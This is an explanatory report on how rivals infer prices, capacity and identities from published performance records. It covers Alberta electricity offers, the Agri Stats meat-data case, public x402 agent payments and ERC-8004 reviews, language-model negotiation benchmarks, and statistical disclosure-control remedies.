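Suppose instead that Buyer 2 pays 106 and Buyer 3 pays 95. Their ranges, 97 to 112 and 88 to 103, are both correct, but the overlap, 97 to 103, contains neither price. An observer who relies on the overlap gets a narrow range that is wrong for both buyers and cannot detect the error from the data.

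More records will usually expose the mistake, because the two ranges stop overlapping as they shrink around 106 and 95. If Buyer 2's range narrows to 102–109 and Buyer 3's to 91–98, no single price fits both, so at least one assumption must be false. If the false assumption is that both buyers pay the same price, the gap shows that Buyer 2 pays at least 4 more than Buyer 3.

A drifting price has the same effect. If a buyer's records from January give a range of 90 to 96 and those from June give 99 to 105, the price probably rose by at least 3. Some contracts tie the price to a public index, and an observer who knows the index can convert the ranges to the same month's level before comparing them.

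An empty overlap doesn't show which assumption failed. The supplier may value some customers more than others, or a broken machine may have caused a breach that seemed to result from a better offer.

A cautious observer can allow from the start for some variation in price between buyers. If any two buyers' prices differ by at most 2, Buyer 1's price lies between 95 and 105. If they can differ by 5, the other buyers' records do not narrow Buyer 1's original range of 92 to 107. A rival therefore needs fairly good evidence that a supplier charges everyone alike. In the American dispute over fetal tissue prices, the government itself had released that evidence.

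### Putting names to unnamed records

Publishers often remove suppliers' names, but the rest of the record may still identify the supplier and so allow linking. A firm whose lorry holds 35 units will tend to deliver in multiples of 35. A salesperson may end every price in 37 cents. Records that all show no deliveries for the same fortnight in August may come from the one factory that closes then. A lawsuit or news report may later name the firm that missed a delivery on 14 March, which identifies the supplier in the record with that date and in any others that show the same patterns.

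Weak clues can add up to a confident match. Suppose a trade has 40 suppliers, and an unnamed record is at first equally likely to belong to any of them. Its quantity is typical of Supplier A and would match one in ten of the others by chance. Its timing also fits Supplier A and would match one in twenty of the others. If the clues are independent, any other supplier has a 1 in 200 chance of matching both. The probability that the record belongs to Supplier A is then 1/(1 + 39/200), or 84%. A third independent clue that would match one in five of the others raises it to 96%.

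A wrong link can inflate a sum without the observer ever finding out. If 12 of the 50 units in the example came from another supplier, the true lower bound on capacity is 38. A wrong link in a price range is more likely to leave no price that fits all the records. An observer who freely discards the records that don't fit will get a consistent range whatever the true price is. It is safer to settle the links using quantities, digits and dates before looking at what they imply about price.

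### Alberta's unnamed offers

The best test of this comes from Alberta's wholesale electricity market. Producers offered each plant's output in up to seven blocks, each with a quantity and a price between $0 and $999.99 per megawatt-hour. They could revise their prices until two hours before the hour of delivery. About ten minutes after each hour, the system operator published every block in the Historical Trading Report, without the names of the producers or plants. It released the names 60 days later. Five large producers controlled about two-thirds of the province's capacity.

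Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, explain how quickly producers could act on the report. It published offers for the hour from 5 to 6 a.m. at about 6:10. By then, the earliest hour for which producers could still change their prices was 9 to 10 a.m. Any reaction should therefore appear at least four hours after the offers that prompted it.

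In August 2013 the province's market monitor, the Market Surveillance Administrator, alleged that some producers were "tagging" their offers with recognisable patterns. Rivals could then see which producer was holding out for a high price and raise their own prices without fear that it would undercut them. The monitor described ten days on which it thought this had happened but did not publish the patterns.

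Brown and colleagues examined offers above $100 from January 2011 to June 2013, a price higher than the cost of running even the most expensive plant. They found that several producers favoured certain block sizes and price endings.

| Producer | Feature | Share of the producer's high offers with this feature | Share of all such offers that were the producer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATCO | 46-megawatt block | 6% | 89% |
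| Capital Power | 51-megawatt block | 9% | 92% |
| TransAlta | 230-megawatt block | 4% | 100% |
| ATCO | Price ending in .25 | 9% | 82% |
| TransAlta | Price ending in .92 | 20% | 94% |

A rival could be sure that a 230-megawatt block was TransAlta's, but would have missed 96% of TransAlta's high offers by looking only for such blocks. The block sizes may have an innocent explanation, since the owner of a 43-megawatt plant will naturally offer 43 megawatts. The cents in the offer prices are harder to explain because they hardly ever affect which plant runs.

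### TransCanada's cents and Capital Power's dollars

TransCanada, the largest of the five, used a pattern of price endings in 86.5% of its offers above $100. On the first of the month, these prices ended in 6, 15, 24, 33, 42, 51 or 60 cents. Each ending rose by one cent a day until the fourth and by ten cents a day from the fifth to the seventh. The cycle began again on the eighth. A price of $712.33 therefore fits the pattern on the eighth but not on the ninth, when $712.34 does.

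A rival that knew the rule and attributed every fitting offer to TransCanada would have been right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the rival, because each could first remove its own offers from the list. Only about 2% of the offers that didn't fit were TransCanada's. The rule works well because few prices match it by accident. It allows seven endings on any given day, so a price with random cents would fit 7% of the time, and Capital Power and ENMAX ended most of their high prices in .00, which never fits.

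Capital Power had a habit of offering at least four blocks at prices exactly a dollar apart. It did this in about a tenth of hours between November 2011 and June 2013, more often when demand was high. One afternoon in February 2013, for instance, it offered blocks at every whole dollar from $936 to $942. If ATCO had attributed such offers to Capital Power, it would have been right 80% of the time, while TransCanada, ENMAX and TransAlta would have been right only about a third of the time.

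The difference arose because ATCO often offered power at whole-dollar prices close to Capital Power's, so ATCO's blocks looked like part of the run. ATCO could remove its own blocks from the published list and identify Capital Power, but the other three rivals couldn't and were misled. A supplier in an ordinary trade has the same advantage over an outsider, because it can recognise its own deliveries among a buyer's unnamed records and focus on the rest.

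### Whether rivals used the names

To check whether anybody had recognised these offers, Brown and colleagues looked for the four-hour delay. Their data from the monitor included the first and final versions of each offer, so they could ignore changes that a producer had planned the day before.

When rivals made a large, sudden change in the quantity they offered above $100, ATCO was 2.5 percentage points more likely to make a sudden change of its own four hours later, and Capital Power was 2.2 points more likely. These reactions are sizeable relative to the companies' usual rates of 12.1% and 6.2%. If TransCanada reacted at all, it did so after three hours, which is too soon for the report to be the cause.

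When one of these three producers raised the price of a block above $100, it also tended to charge 14 to 18 cents more for every extra dollar at the lower end of its rivals' high prices four hours earlier. Rivals' higher prices made no clear difference, as one would expect if the producer was trying to price its block just below the cheapest of the expensive offers.

The evidence that producers distinguished between rivals is weaker. Capital Power reacted most to ATCO, while ATCO reacted to TransCanada and Capital Power, and none of the three clearly reacted to a change at four hours that involved only other producers. But when Brown, Eckert and Lin tested each producer's different reactions together, only ATCO's were statistically significant, and only barely. The operator also published every plant's output in real time, with names, so ATCO may have had other ways to tell who had changed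 an offer. The researchers couldn't see the exact time of each revision.

It is also unclear why a producer would want its rivals to recognise it. Brown and Eckert (2019), in *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, heard from people in the industry that a trader might mark offers to find them quickly in the public list. They suggest boredom as another possible reason. To test whether producers were coordinating, they simulated what each would have earned in 2013 from different offers, taking its rivals' behaviour as given. Capital Power could have raised its expected hourly profit by up to 18.5% by lowering its prices at times when it was using its dollar pattern. TransCanada could also have gained from different offers, but ATCO's offers were consistent with maximising its own profit.

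A producer acting alone would not usually pass up that much profit, so the result supports the monitor's suspicion. It isn't conclusive, because the simulation counted only profits from the spot market. A producer about to negotiate long-term contracts, for example, might accept lower profits today to keep the spot price high.

### Teaching a computer to recognise producers

TransCanada's pattern began in May 2010 and stopped in August 2013, around when the monitor published its allegations. After that, its cents looked random. Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2023), in *Information and Transparency*, asked how well a computer could identify the producers before and after the change.

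They used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and takes their majority answer. For each month from May to December 2013, they trained it on three earlier months of named offers, allowing for the 60-day delay, and then used it to label the current month's unnamed ones. Its inputs included the size of each block, the dollars and cents in its price, how often the same cents appeared that hour, and how the block compared with its neighbours in the price ranking.

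A single tree, built for illustration, shows how this works. In May 2013, TransCanada made 22% of the offers that ATCO would have had to label. The tree first kept blocks smaller than 66.5 megawatts, then those with prices ending in 6 to 84 cents, then those whose price endings matched several other blocks in the same hour. TransCanada had made 49% of the remaining offers, and further splits narrowed them down. The program did not have the seven-day cycle as an input, but its cut-offs closely fit TransCanada's habits.

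Before August 2013, ATCO's program labelled 86% of offers correctly on average. But only the biggest suspects had labels of their own and everyone else counted as "other", so labelling every offer "other" would have been right about 63% of the time in May. The program's attributions to TransCanada are a better test of its accuracy. They were correct 88% of the time from May to July, but below 50% of the time in September.

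Changing its habits hid TransCanada for about three months. The program began to recover by November, when it could learn from the named offers from August. The cents in TransCanada's new prices were less informative, but the dollar amounts and its block sizes still helped identify it.

### How much the published offers raised prices

Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, estimated what the report cost consumers. They used a confidential database that recorded the time of every revision. For each of the 52,584 hours from 2010 to 2015, they reversed the price changes producers had made in the last hour before the deadline, after the final usable report had come out, and recalculated the market price. Actual prices were on average $2.48 per megawatt-hour, or about 4.2%, higher than the recalculated prices. Over the six years, this added about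 $1.14 billion to the cost of Alberta's electricity.

On 6 September 2011, the report published just after 6 a.m. showed no offers between $620 and $955.65. Producers had until 7 a.m. to change their prices for the hour from 9 to 10. In those 50 minutes or so, they moved 542 megawatts to prices between $920.56 and $955.01. The highest of these prices was 64 cents below the top of the gap. The market price for the hour was $848.80.

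The gap in prices was enough to do this without any names. The $1.14 billion is therefore an estimate of what the offers themselves were worth to producers, and it is little help in estimating the value of knowing who made them.

The estimate is also uncertain in both directions. Producers would have made some of the last-hour changes without the report, and earlier reports may have prompted earlier changes that the method leaves in place. Brown, Eckert and Lin had a further objection to similar calculations that the monitor and ENMAX put to the regulator. Producers who knew they would get no report to react to might have made different offers in the first place. (Olmstead and Ayres both held senior posts at the monitor, which had asked the regulator to act.)

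The random forest had to be trained on the named offers, published 60 days later, so old names can make today's unnamed offers easier to interpret. Olmstead and colleagues thought the named offers were too old to affect anyone's strategy much, which may be right for a rival that uses them only to learn today's prices.

In May 2017 the regulator, the Alberta Utilities Commission, ordered the operator to stop publishing the offers. Brown and colleagues report that the majority found the published offers had helped producers increase their market power in certain conditions, leading to prices that did not reflect a competitive market. The commission also accepted that producers could use the data for signalling, but found that the evidence did not show that the report had facilitated coordination "in any specific instance". The monitor's submission to the hearing had not mentioned tagging, and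 none of the statistical evidence covered price patterns. The ruling therefore did not establish whether TransCanada had used the cents in its offer prices to signal to anyone.

### Meat processors and the "naming process"

Alberta's producers may have wanted their rivals to recognise them. In the American meat industry, a government lawsuit alleged, companies deduced each other's identities. In June 2026, the Federal Register (2026) republished the complaint against Agri Stats, the data company that circulated the industry's figures. The case settled without a ruling on whether the allegations were true. The settlement would stop Agri Stats from sharing most company- and plant-level data.

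Agri Stats took data directly from the ledgers of most large chicken, pork and turkey processors, converted the data to common measures and sent the results back to the processors in "books" on farming, slaughter, sales and profits. (It paused the pork and turkey reports in late 2019.) Many tables had a row for each plant, identified by a number instead of a name. The books listed the participating companies and plants at the front.

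The complaint explains how a processor could work out which plant a row belonged to. Someone who knew the industry would recognise a plant in one table by an unusual product or feature of its operations, then look for the same figure in the other books. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places, which made it possible to match a plant's number across books.

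Extra decimal places make a plant much easier to identify. Suppose a table covers 200 plants and the digits after the decimal point are effectively random. The chance that at least one other plant shares a given plant's digits is about 2% with four decimal places and about 86% with two. The third and fourth decimal places probably help very little in comparing plants' costs, but they identify a plant almost as well as its name would.

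Tyson had a "naming process" for pork plants that involved several departments, and employees met regularly to analyse competitors' prices with the names restored. At Mountaire, a chicken processor, one employee considered this part of her official duties. A Butterball employee boasted of being able to identify the companies in a turkey profit ranking "with 100% certainty". The complaint lists only 15 turkey processors, so there weren't many candidates. The Alberta researchers could check each guess against the true name, but there is no such check on the Butterball employee's claim.

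The list of participants also helped, since every row a processor identified left fewer possible names for the rest. Changes to the list could have helped even more. Seaboard temporarily left the pork reports in 2017, and a Smithfield executive wrote to Agri Stats to ask when it would return. Anyone with the tables from before and after Seaboard left could have looked for the rows that disappeared. The complaint also alleges that processors told Agri Stats that subscribers were working out which company each row belonged to, and that Agri Stats did nothing to stop them.

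Once a reader knows which plant a row describes, several harmless-looking columns can be combined to estimate that plant's output. The pork reports gave the number of pigs killed per operating hour, the number of shifts and the weekly hours on each shift. A plant that kills 1,000 pigs an hour and runs two 40-hour shifts a week processes 80,000 pigs a week. The chicken reports gave the number of breeding chicks that each plant's farms had taken in. These birds start laying about six months later, so competitors could tell from a jump in one row that a particular plant was preparing to expand. According to the complaint, Butterball used rows it had matched to competitors to follow their output, and Cargill kept a spreadsheet of the turkey prices of Butterball, Jennie-O, Cooper Farms and Perdue.

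For some products, a processor could have found a rival's price without identifying the company behind any row. The weekly chicken sales reports showed a processor its own price and quantity beside the average price and total quantity for all sellers. According to the complaint, sometimes only two processors sold comparable items. Suppose two firms together sell 100,000 pounds of a product at an average of $1.62 a pound, and one of them knows that it sold 40,000 pounds at $1.50. Total revenue was $162,000 and the first firm received $60,000, so the other must have received $102,000 for 60,000 pounds, or $1.70 a pound.

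## What do the records left by AI agents reveal today?

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and can buy services as they work, leave some records that anyone can read for free. The meat processors, by contrast, had to subscribe to Agri Stats and then work out which company each row described. One public system, x402, settles the agents' payments, and another, ERC-8004, holds their identities and their customers' reviews.

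Unlike most performance records, an x402 payment shows the price but not whether the supplier delivered.

### What an x402 payment shows

Suppose an agent asks a website for a company's credit report. The site replies with "402 Payment Required", a dormant web code that gives x402 its name, and states its price. The agent repeats the request with a signed permission to take the money. A company called a facilitator checks the permission and submits the payment to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Nearly all the money moves in USDC, a digital token worth a dollar. Here is a made-up payment:

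| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's address | 0x71a… | Everyone |
| Recipient's address | 0x3c9… | Everyone |
| Amount | 0.05 USDC | Everyone |
| Time | 14 March, 10:42:07 | Everyone |
| Payment number | Unique to this payment | Everyone |
| Web address of the service | /credit-report/full | Seller and facilitator |
| Whether the report arrived | No entry | Buyer and seller |

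The addresses are account numbers, not names, but a seller has to publish its address to get paid.

A rival can learn the posted price by making a request, since the site states it before taking payment. The ledger also shows what customers paid, how often and when. Adding up the payments to a seller's address gives its revenue through x402.

The ledger is weak evidence of delivery. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* that the facilitator usually verifies the payment, then the seller does the work, and then the facilitator moves the money. A completed payment therefore suggests that the seller had finished the work. But some sellers hand over the result only after they have been paid, so a dishonest one could take the money and send nothing. The buyer can't reverse the payment as it might with a credit card.

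### What a review shows

An ERC-8004 registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. Registration is cheap, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026. Most are probably not working businesses. When Xiong and colleagues checked three blockchains in May, only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

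A customer can review an agent by publishing a score and two labels for what the score measures, such as "uptime" or "successRate". The ledger also shows the agent's number and the reviewer's address. The review can link to a file that names the task and gives a proof of payment, which is either the payment number from the table above or the ledger's reference for the transaction. Both the file and the proof are optional.

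A success-rate score is close to a completion flag, but reviewers use score labels inconsistently. On Ethereum, some scores labelled "review" seem to be out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, all 2,946 scores labelled "trade" were 0 and all 957 labelled "miner-vouch" were 1, so an observer can't use either set to tell a good week from a bad one.

Some reviewers claim to report an agent's revenue. The 732 revenue scores on Base averaged about 1,640, which would be dollars if the reviewers followed the standard's example. But the agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace on Base had received an average of $16.74. The agents in the two groups may differ, and some may earn money in other ways, but a rival would be unwise to rely on the reviews.

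Very few reviews contain evidence that the reviewer bought anything. Xiong and colleagues collected about 155,000 reviews and found that at least 98.7% on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. No more than 0.6% had a proof of payment. Some customers might have paid without including proof, so the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the type of payment x402 uses. Only 6.2% had.

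### If every review had a proof of payment

An observer could use the payment number in a review to look up the price, the buyer and the time. The observer would then have the price and the completion flag for the same job, and could use them to work out what remains hidden.

Suppose an agent sells an hour of computing for $2.00. A third party holds the buyer's money in escrow and returns it if the agent fails to deliver. A review shows that the agent delivered when others were paying $2.60 for an hour. By the inequality used earlier for contracts, price plus goodwill was at least $2.60, so goodwill was at least 60 cents.

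If the buyer had paid the agent the $2.00 directly, with no way to get it back, only goodwill would have stopped the agent from selling the hour to someone else. The same delivery would then show that goodwill was worth at least $2.60 to the agent.

Capacity would be easier to infer too. Payments show how many requests customers bought, and reviews would show when the service began to fail. If an agent handled 1,100 paid requests in one hour without complaints and failed some customers in an hour with 1,300, its capacity is probably between 1,100 and 1,300 requests an hour.

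The observer could do this for thousands of agents at once because each review gives the agent's number. Unlike in Alberta, the observer would not need to recognise a supplier by its price endings.

Some jobs already leave almost all of this information in one place, as a record of contract performance that includes the price. The Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for hiring agents, holds payments in escrow. As Xiong and colleagues explain, its public log lists the client, the provider, the budget, the expiry date, and whether the escrow released the money to the provider or refunded it.

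Connecting those jobs to the reviews is harder. Of 669 reviews on Base that gave an x402 payment number, 668 led to this escrow. The deposit doesn't include a job number, and none of the providers' addresses matched a payment address in the registry. An observer can therefore follow a provider's jobs without knowing which registered agent the provider is. The observer might guess the match from the amount and time for an unusual job, but not for one of a thousand 5-cent requests.

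### Counting the payments on Base

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts x402 payments on Base. The ledger doesn't label these payments, so the paper counts USDC transfers that used the kind of signed permission x402 uses and came through one of 30 known facilitators. It finds 136.7 million payments in the 280 days from 17 September 2025, worth $44.1 million in total, or an average of 32 cents each.

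Sellers' revenue was reconstructed by matching the payment addresses in the cryptocurrency company Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services to the ledger. The 25,163 listings for Base contained only 811 distinct addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment. The median revenue of those 624 was $3.96, and only 249 had earned $10 or more.

This gives the revenue of an address, not of a product. If an address sells one service at 1 cent and another at 5 cents, a rival can tell the two apart by payment size, but not if both cost the same.

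Ling and colleagues then asked how many of the payments were between independent parties. They traced where the payers' money came from and where the recipients sent it, and sorted the payments into three groups.

| Group | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal to a linked cluster | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Everything else | 15.0% | 29.1% |

A payment counted as fictitious if the payer and recipient were the same address, or if the money only circulated within a closed group. Three addresses made 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other.

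Payments were classed as internal when they passed between addresses that seemed to belong together, usually because one source had funded them, and at least a little money left the group. In the largest such group, the funder gave 337 addresses either $40 or $50 each. They made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. This may be a company's internal bookkeeping rather than an attempt to deceive anyone, and Ling and colleagues make no claim about the motive. Either way, the payments don't show what an independent customer would pay.

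Together the first two groups make up 85% of all payments. Common funding is not conclusive, since a company that manages wallets for its customers may fund them all from one account. If Ling and colleagues left every cluster without a second piece of evidence out of these groups, the share would fall to 72%.

It is easy to see how so many could accumulate. Public rankings list services by their number of payments, and the facilitator pays the network fee, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about a quarter of a cent per payment. The operator of the largest cluster spent only $6,917 that it didn't get back. In January 2026, when the biggest facilitator began to charge for each payment, the number of payments had its largest sustained fall. (Some clusters were also winding down that month, so the fee may not have been the only cause.)

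### What manufactured records do to an estimate

Suppose a seller makes 100 real sales at $1.00 each and sends itself 900 payments of 1 cent. A rival who treats every payment in the ledger as a sale will count 1,000 sales instead of 100 and calculate an average price of about 11 cents. The rival's estimate of total revenue will be only 9% too high, so checking it against another source may not expose the mistake.

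Using the median makes the price estimate worse here, because most of the payments are false and the median is 1 cent. The median helped in the electricity example because only 5% of the prices were wrong.

Deliveries usually give a lower bound on a seller's capacity, but manufactured payments make that bound unreliable too. A seller on x402 can appear to have served a million customers in a day without serving any.

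About $13.3 million reached addresses in Coinbase's catalogue, but only $187,861 of it came from payments classed as neither fictitious nor internal. A rival who added up all the payments could overestimate the sellers' independent revenue by a factor of about 70. The true error may be smaller, because some internal payments might reflect real purchases that customers made elsewhere.

Simple filters solve only part of the problem. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain data company TRM, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains. Removing self-payments, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. A cluster with 337 paying addresses would easily pass the ten-buyer filter. Ling and colleagues conclude that the independent part of the money on Base could be anything from $187,861 to $20.3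 million.

Hodge also estimated that only 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million came from AI agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. The test assumed that an agent pays varying amounts, so it would have missed an agent that buys the same service every day. Whether a buyer is an agent or a simple script matters little to a rival studying prices, because both pay the same posted price.

The time of day helps distinguish real customers from fictitious ones. Ling and colleagues found that customers of advertised services outside the clusters paid mostly at certain hours, while the addresses behind fictitious payments were active around the clock. Given one payer of each kind, a rival could use this difference to tell which was which 85% of the time. That is accurate enough to reduce the effect of fictitious payments on an average, but the rival would still misjudge many individual payers.

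Reviews have the same problem. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose addresses had first received money from a common source. These made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without them, 87% of the reviewed agents on Base would have no reviews. The percentages may be too high because common funding is not conclusive, as with the payment data. However, the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which independent customers would be unlikely to do.

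Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring every review to refer to a real payment or task. This would make reviews far more informative but wouldn't keep out fakes. An operator could pay its own agent a cent, cite the payment in a glowing review and get the cent back. An observer would still have to trace the money before using the linked records to estimate a price or capacity.

### What the facilitator sees

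A facilitator has much better data than the public. To have a payment checked, the seller sends the facilitator the amount, the recipient, the time limit and the web address of the service. The request format in Circle's *Verify an x402 payment payload* also has fields for a description and the type of file. Stantchev (2026) adds in *Hardening x402* that buyers may include a reason for the purchase, and that x402 doesn't oblige anyone to delete this information.

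The public may see 500 payments of 5 cents to one address, while the facilitator can see that 450 were for credit reports and 50 were for translations. The facilitator may even be able to tell from the web address of a request which company a customer is investigating.

The facilitator may also be able to infer whether each job was completed, which the ledger omits. If a seller follows the usual order, it asks the facilitator to verify the payment before the work and to settle it afterwards. A verified payment that never settles then suggests that the seller failed to deliver, although the payment itself might have failed.

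The time between the two requests is roughly how long the job took, including any wait. If a seller gets 8 jobs an hour and this time averages half an hour, the simplest queueing model from earlier implies that the seller is using 80% of its capacity. An outsider who sees only the final payment can't make this calculation.

Coinbase handled 64% of the payments in the Base census. A facilitator with that share would know more about most sellers than any rival could learn from the ledger, and it would be a formidable competitor if it sold the same services.

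### Can language models make these inferences?

The agents themselves could be the observers. An agent about to buy a service might read the seller's history and work out the lowest price the seller would accept. Two experiments from May 2026 tested the related skill of inferring what the other side wants during a negotiation.

In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models bargain over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. Each model played 1,800 rounds of negotiation against opponents whose limit price, urgency and bargaining style were hidden. The researchers had written the opponents' rules, so they knew the true values and could compare them with the model's guesses after every offer.

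For every leading model, the average error in its guesses stayed flat or grew over ten exchanges of offers, even though each offer was new evidence. Most of the error came from misjudging the opponent's style, so the models were better at inferring the limit price than the average error suggests.

Better guesses didn't guarantee better deals either. Grok 4.20 had the smallest error but captured 60% of the available gain, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden values closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-ideal strategy, while giving it the true values closed the whole gap. A model like this would probably gain much more from a record that reveals a seller's exact price or cost than from one that only narrows the range.

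The other experiment, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), had models negotiate with each other. They could infer their partner's preferences better than chance from the conversation alone, and did much better when they received information about those preferences. But the final price depended mainly on the first price proposed, and only weakly on how much each side cared about price.

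Neither experiment required the models to estimate a price from a list of kept and broken contracts, or to identify the supplier in an unnamed record. Those tasks may suit models better than bargaining, because a model can write a short program to compare ranges or add up payments. Newer models may also be better at both these tasks and bargaining.

Deciding which records to trust could be the harder part. Ling and colleagues asked seven people to judge whether each of 500 payers was an independent customer, based on the payer's behaviour. The seven reached no clear verdict on 62 of them.

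## Which changes to a record limit what rivals can infer?

The publisher of a performance record can make these inferences harder by omitting details or making them less precise, though this usually makes the record less useful to the buyers who rely on it. We can compare the options using the earlier supplier that delivered at a spot price of 112 and breached for a better offer at 127, with damages of 20 and no goodwill.

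| What the publisher does | What the rival has to allow for | Range for the price |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | Nothing | 92 to 107 |
| Gives dates only by month | Spot prices from 105 to 130 that month | 85 to 110 |
| Leaves out payments | Damages from 10 to 30 | 82 to 117 |
| Waits three months | A change of up to 3 in the price | 89 to 110 |
| Does all three | All of these | 72 to 123 |

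### Dates by month

A rival who knows only the month must assume that the delivery took place at the month's lowest spot price and the breach at its highest. The delivery then shows that the contract price is at least 105 − 20 = 85, and the breach shows that it is below 130 − 20 = 110.

This works only if prices move during the month. If the spot price stayed between 111 and 113 in the month of the delivery, the lower limit falls only from 92 to 91.

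It also fails if the supplier has many contracts. Suppose 20 of them fell due at random times in a month when spot prices were spread evenly from 105 to 130, and the supplier kept 12. If it breached only for better offers, the 12 it kept were those that fell due when spot prices were lowest. Its threshold was therefore about 120, which is 60% of the way up the range, and this gives a contract price of about 100. The estimate would typically be off by about 3. An annual success rate has the same weakness.

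Monthly dates don't fully hide how busy a supplier is either. The workshop in the earlier example received 8 orders a week and took half a week on average to complete each one. Any order that arrived in one month and left in the next was unfinished at the end of the first. A rival who counts these orders will find about 4 in an average month, and can use Little's law to divide that by 8 orders a week and get half a week. The count varies a lot, so even a year of records would give only a rough estimate.

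If a record leaves out dates, buyers cannot tell a supplier that was a day late from one that was three weeks late. The publisher can fix this by giving the number of days late instead of the dates, but that number can be evidence of a supplier's costs, as it was for Minnesota's road builders.

### Payments and quantities

Leaving out payments hides the most when damages follow the market price. Under that rule, a rival who sees a payment of 270 on ten units at a market price of 127 can calculate that the contract price was exactly 100, but can infer almost nothing about price from the completion flag alone. When damages are fixed, the rival only has to guess their size. If every supplier in the trade uses the same standard contract, the rival already knows the size, and leaving out payments hides nothing.

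Rounding is a milder option. If the publisher rounds the payment of 270 to the nearest 100, the payment could be anything from 250 to 350 and the price anything from 92 to 102. Rounding hides more when the payment is a small percentage of the price. In the earlier example, rounding the late penalty of 30 to the nearest 10 leaves a price range of 83 to 117.

If a record omits payments, a buyer can't tell whether the supplier compensated the customers whose contracts it breached. A yes-or-no field for whether the supplier paid what it owed would preserve most of that information.

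Rounding quantities makes capacity harder to infer. In the week when four buyers received 15, 14, 12 and 9 units, a rival with all the records could add them up to get a capacity of 50. Rounded to the nearest 5, the deliveries become 15, 15, 10 and 10. Each could be off by up to 2, so the total could be anything from 42 to 58. However, the errors tend to cancel out over many weeks. If the supplier hits its limit in ten different weeks and divides its output differently each time, the average of the rounded totals will typically be within about one unit of 50. Rounding also makes the records less useful to buyers. If 15 units of a 17-unit order arrive, the record shows 15 out of 15 but still marks the contract as not honored, and buyers can't tell why.

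### Delay

A delay protects a number better when the number changes often. An hour's delay could make a Lightning balance useless to a rival, but many contract prices last a year. The Justice Department's statement on the Agri Stats settlement, published in the Federal Register, cites contracts renewed every six or twelve months, for which information several months old may still be current. Old records can also help a rival interpret new ones, as the named offers did in Alberta.

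The safest time to publish a record is after the contract has ended and the buyer has awarded the next one, because a rival most wants the price when it is bidding for the replacement. But this delay also harms other buyers the most, since a supplier that starts failing in the first month of a two-year contract could look reliable to them for almost two years.

### Totals and subtraction

A publisher can also add several suppliers' figures together and publish only the total. But if Supplier A delivers 50 units and Supplier B delivers 30, B can subtract its own 30 from the published 80 to find A's figure. Similarly, a meat processor could work out the price charged by its only rival in a product.

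Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, because they publish totals for industries in which a region may have only two or three firms. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for official statisticians, describes their usual remedies. One is to require a minimum number of contributors to each total, normally three. With three suppliers, none can find another's figure by subtracting its own from the total, but two could find the third's by pooling their figures, as could an adviser who works for both.

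A third supplier gives little protection if it is tiny. Suppose Supplier C delivers 4 units, bringing the total to 84. B subtracts its own 30 and gets 54, which is only 8% above A's true figure of 50.

The "p% rule" prevents this by limiting how closely one contributor can estimate another. (Here *p* is a percentage chosen by the office, not the contract price.) Write *X* for the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the two largest contributions. The office withholds the total if

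*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁.

The left-hand side is the total contributed by the smaller suppliers, which equals the error in the second-largest supplier's estimate of the largest supplier's contribution. No other single contributor can estimate another's contribution with a smaller percentage error, so the office needs to check only this estimate. If *p* is 10, the smaller suppliers must contribute at least 5 units to hide A's 50. C's 4 units are too few, so the office withholds the total of 84. If C had delivered 10 units, the total would be 90 and B's estimate would be 60, which is 20% too high, so the office could publish the total.

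sdcTools insists that the office keep *p* secret. Suppose B sees the total of 90 and knows that it is the second-largest supplier. A and C delivered 60 between them, so A delivered at most 60. If B also knows that the office uses 10%, C must have delivered at least a tenth as much as A, and A can't have delivered more than 54. B's estimate is now only 8% too high, which the rule was meant to prevent.

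Some offices instead combine a minimum number of contributors with a cap on the largest one's share. sdcTools calls this inadequate because it ignores what the second-largest contributor knows. In its example, the total is 100,000 and the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The total passes a 90% cap, but the second-largest firm can estimate the largest contribution at 51,000, only 2% too high.

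Withholding one figure is often not enough, because readers can recover it from the others. If an office publishes a sector's total output as 56,600 and two of its three parts as 47,600 and 8,002, anyone can subtract to find that the third is 998. The office has to withhold a second part.

Even if a publisher withholds individual deliveries, rivals can use the published totals to bound them. Suppose Suppliers A and B delivered 7 and 3 units, and Buyers 1 and 2 received 6 and 4. A must have delivered at least 3 of Buyer 1's 6 units, because B delivered only 3 in total, and A can't have delivered more than 6 to Buyer 1, because Buyer 1 received only 6.

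A total across suppliers is almost useless for judging reliability. A buyer may learn that suppliers together delivered 93% of what they promised, but not which ones to avoid. Totals suit a publisher whose readers want to follow the market, and Agri Stats is now supposed to become that kind of publisher.

### The Agri Stats settlement

The proposed judgment against Agri Stats, filed in May 2026, combines several of these changes. Under the terms in the Federal Register, the company would have to stop issuing its sales reports. Its other reports could no longer list the participants, rank them or show how many had contributed to a figure. Those details had helped processors work out whose data they were reading. Agri Stats could still publish totals, averages and averages for each quartile (the lowest quarter of the data, the next quarter and so on). Each processor could see its own figures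 and which quartile they fell in.

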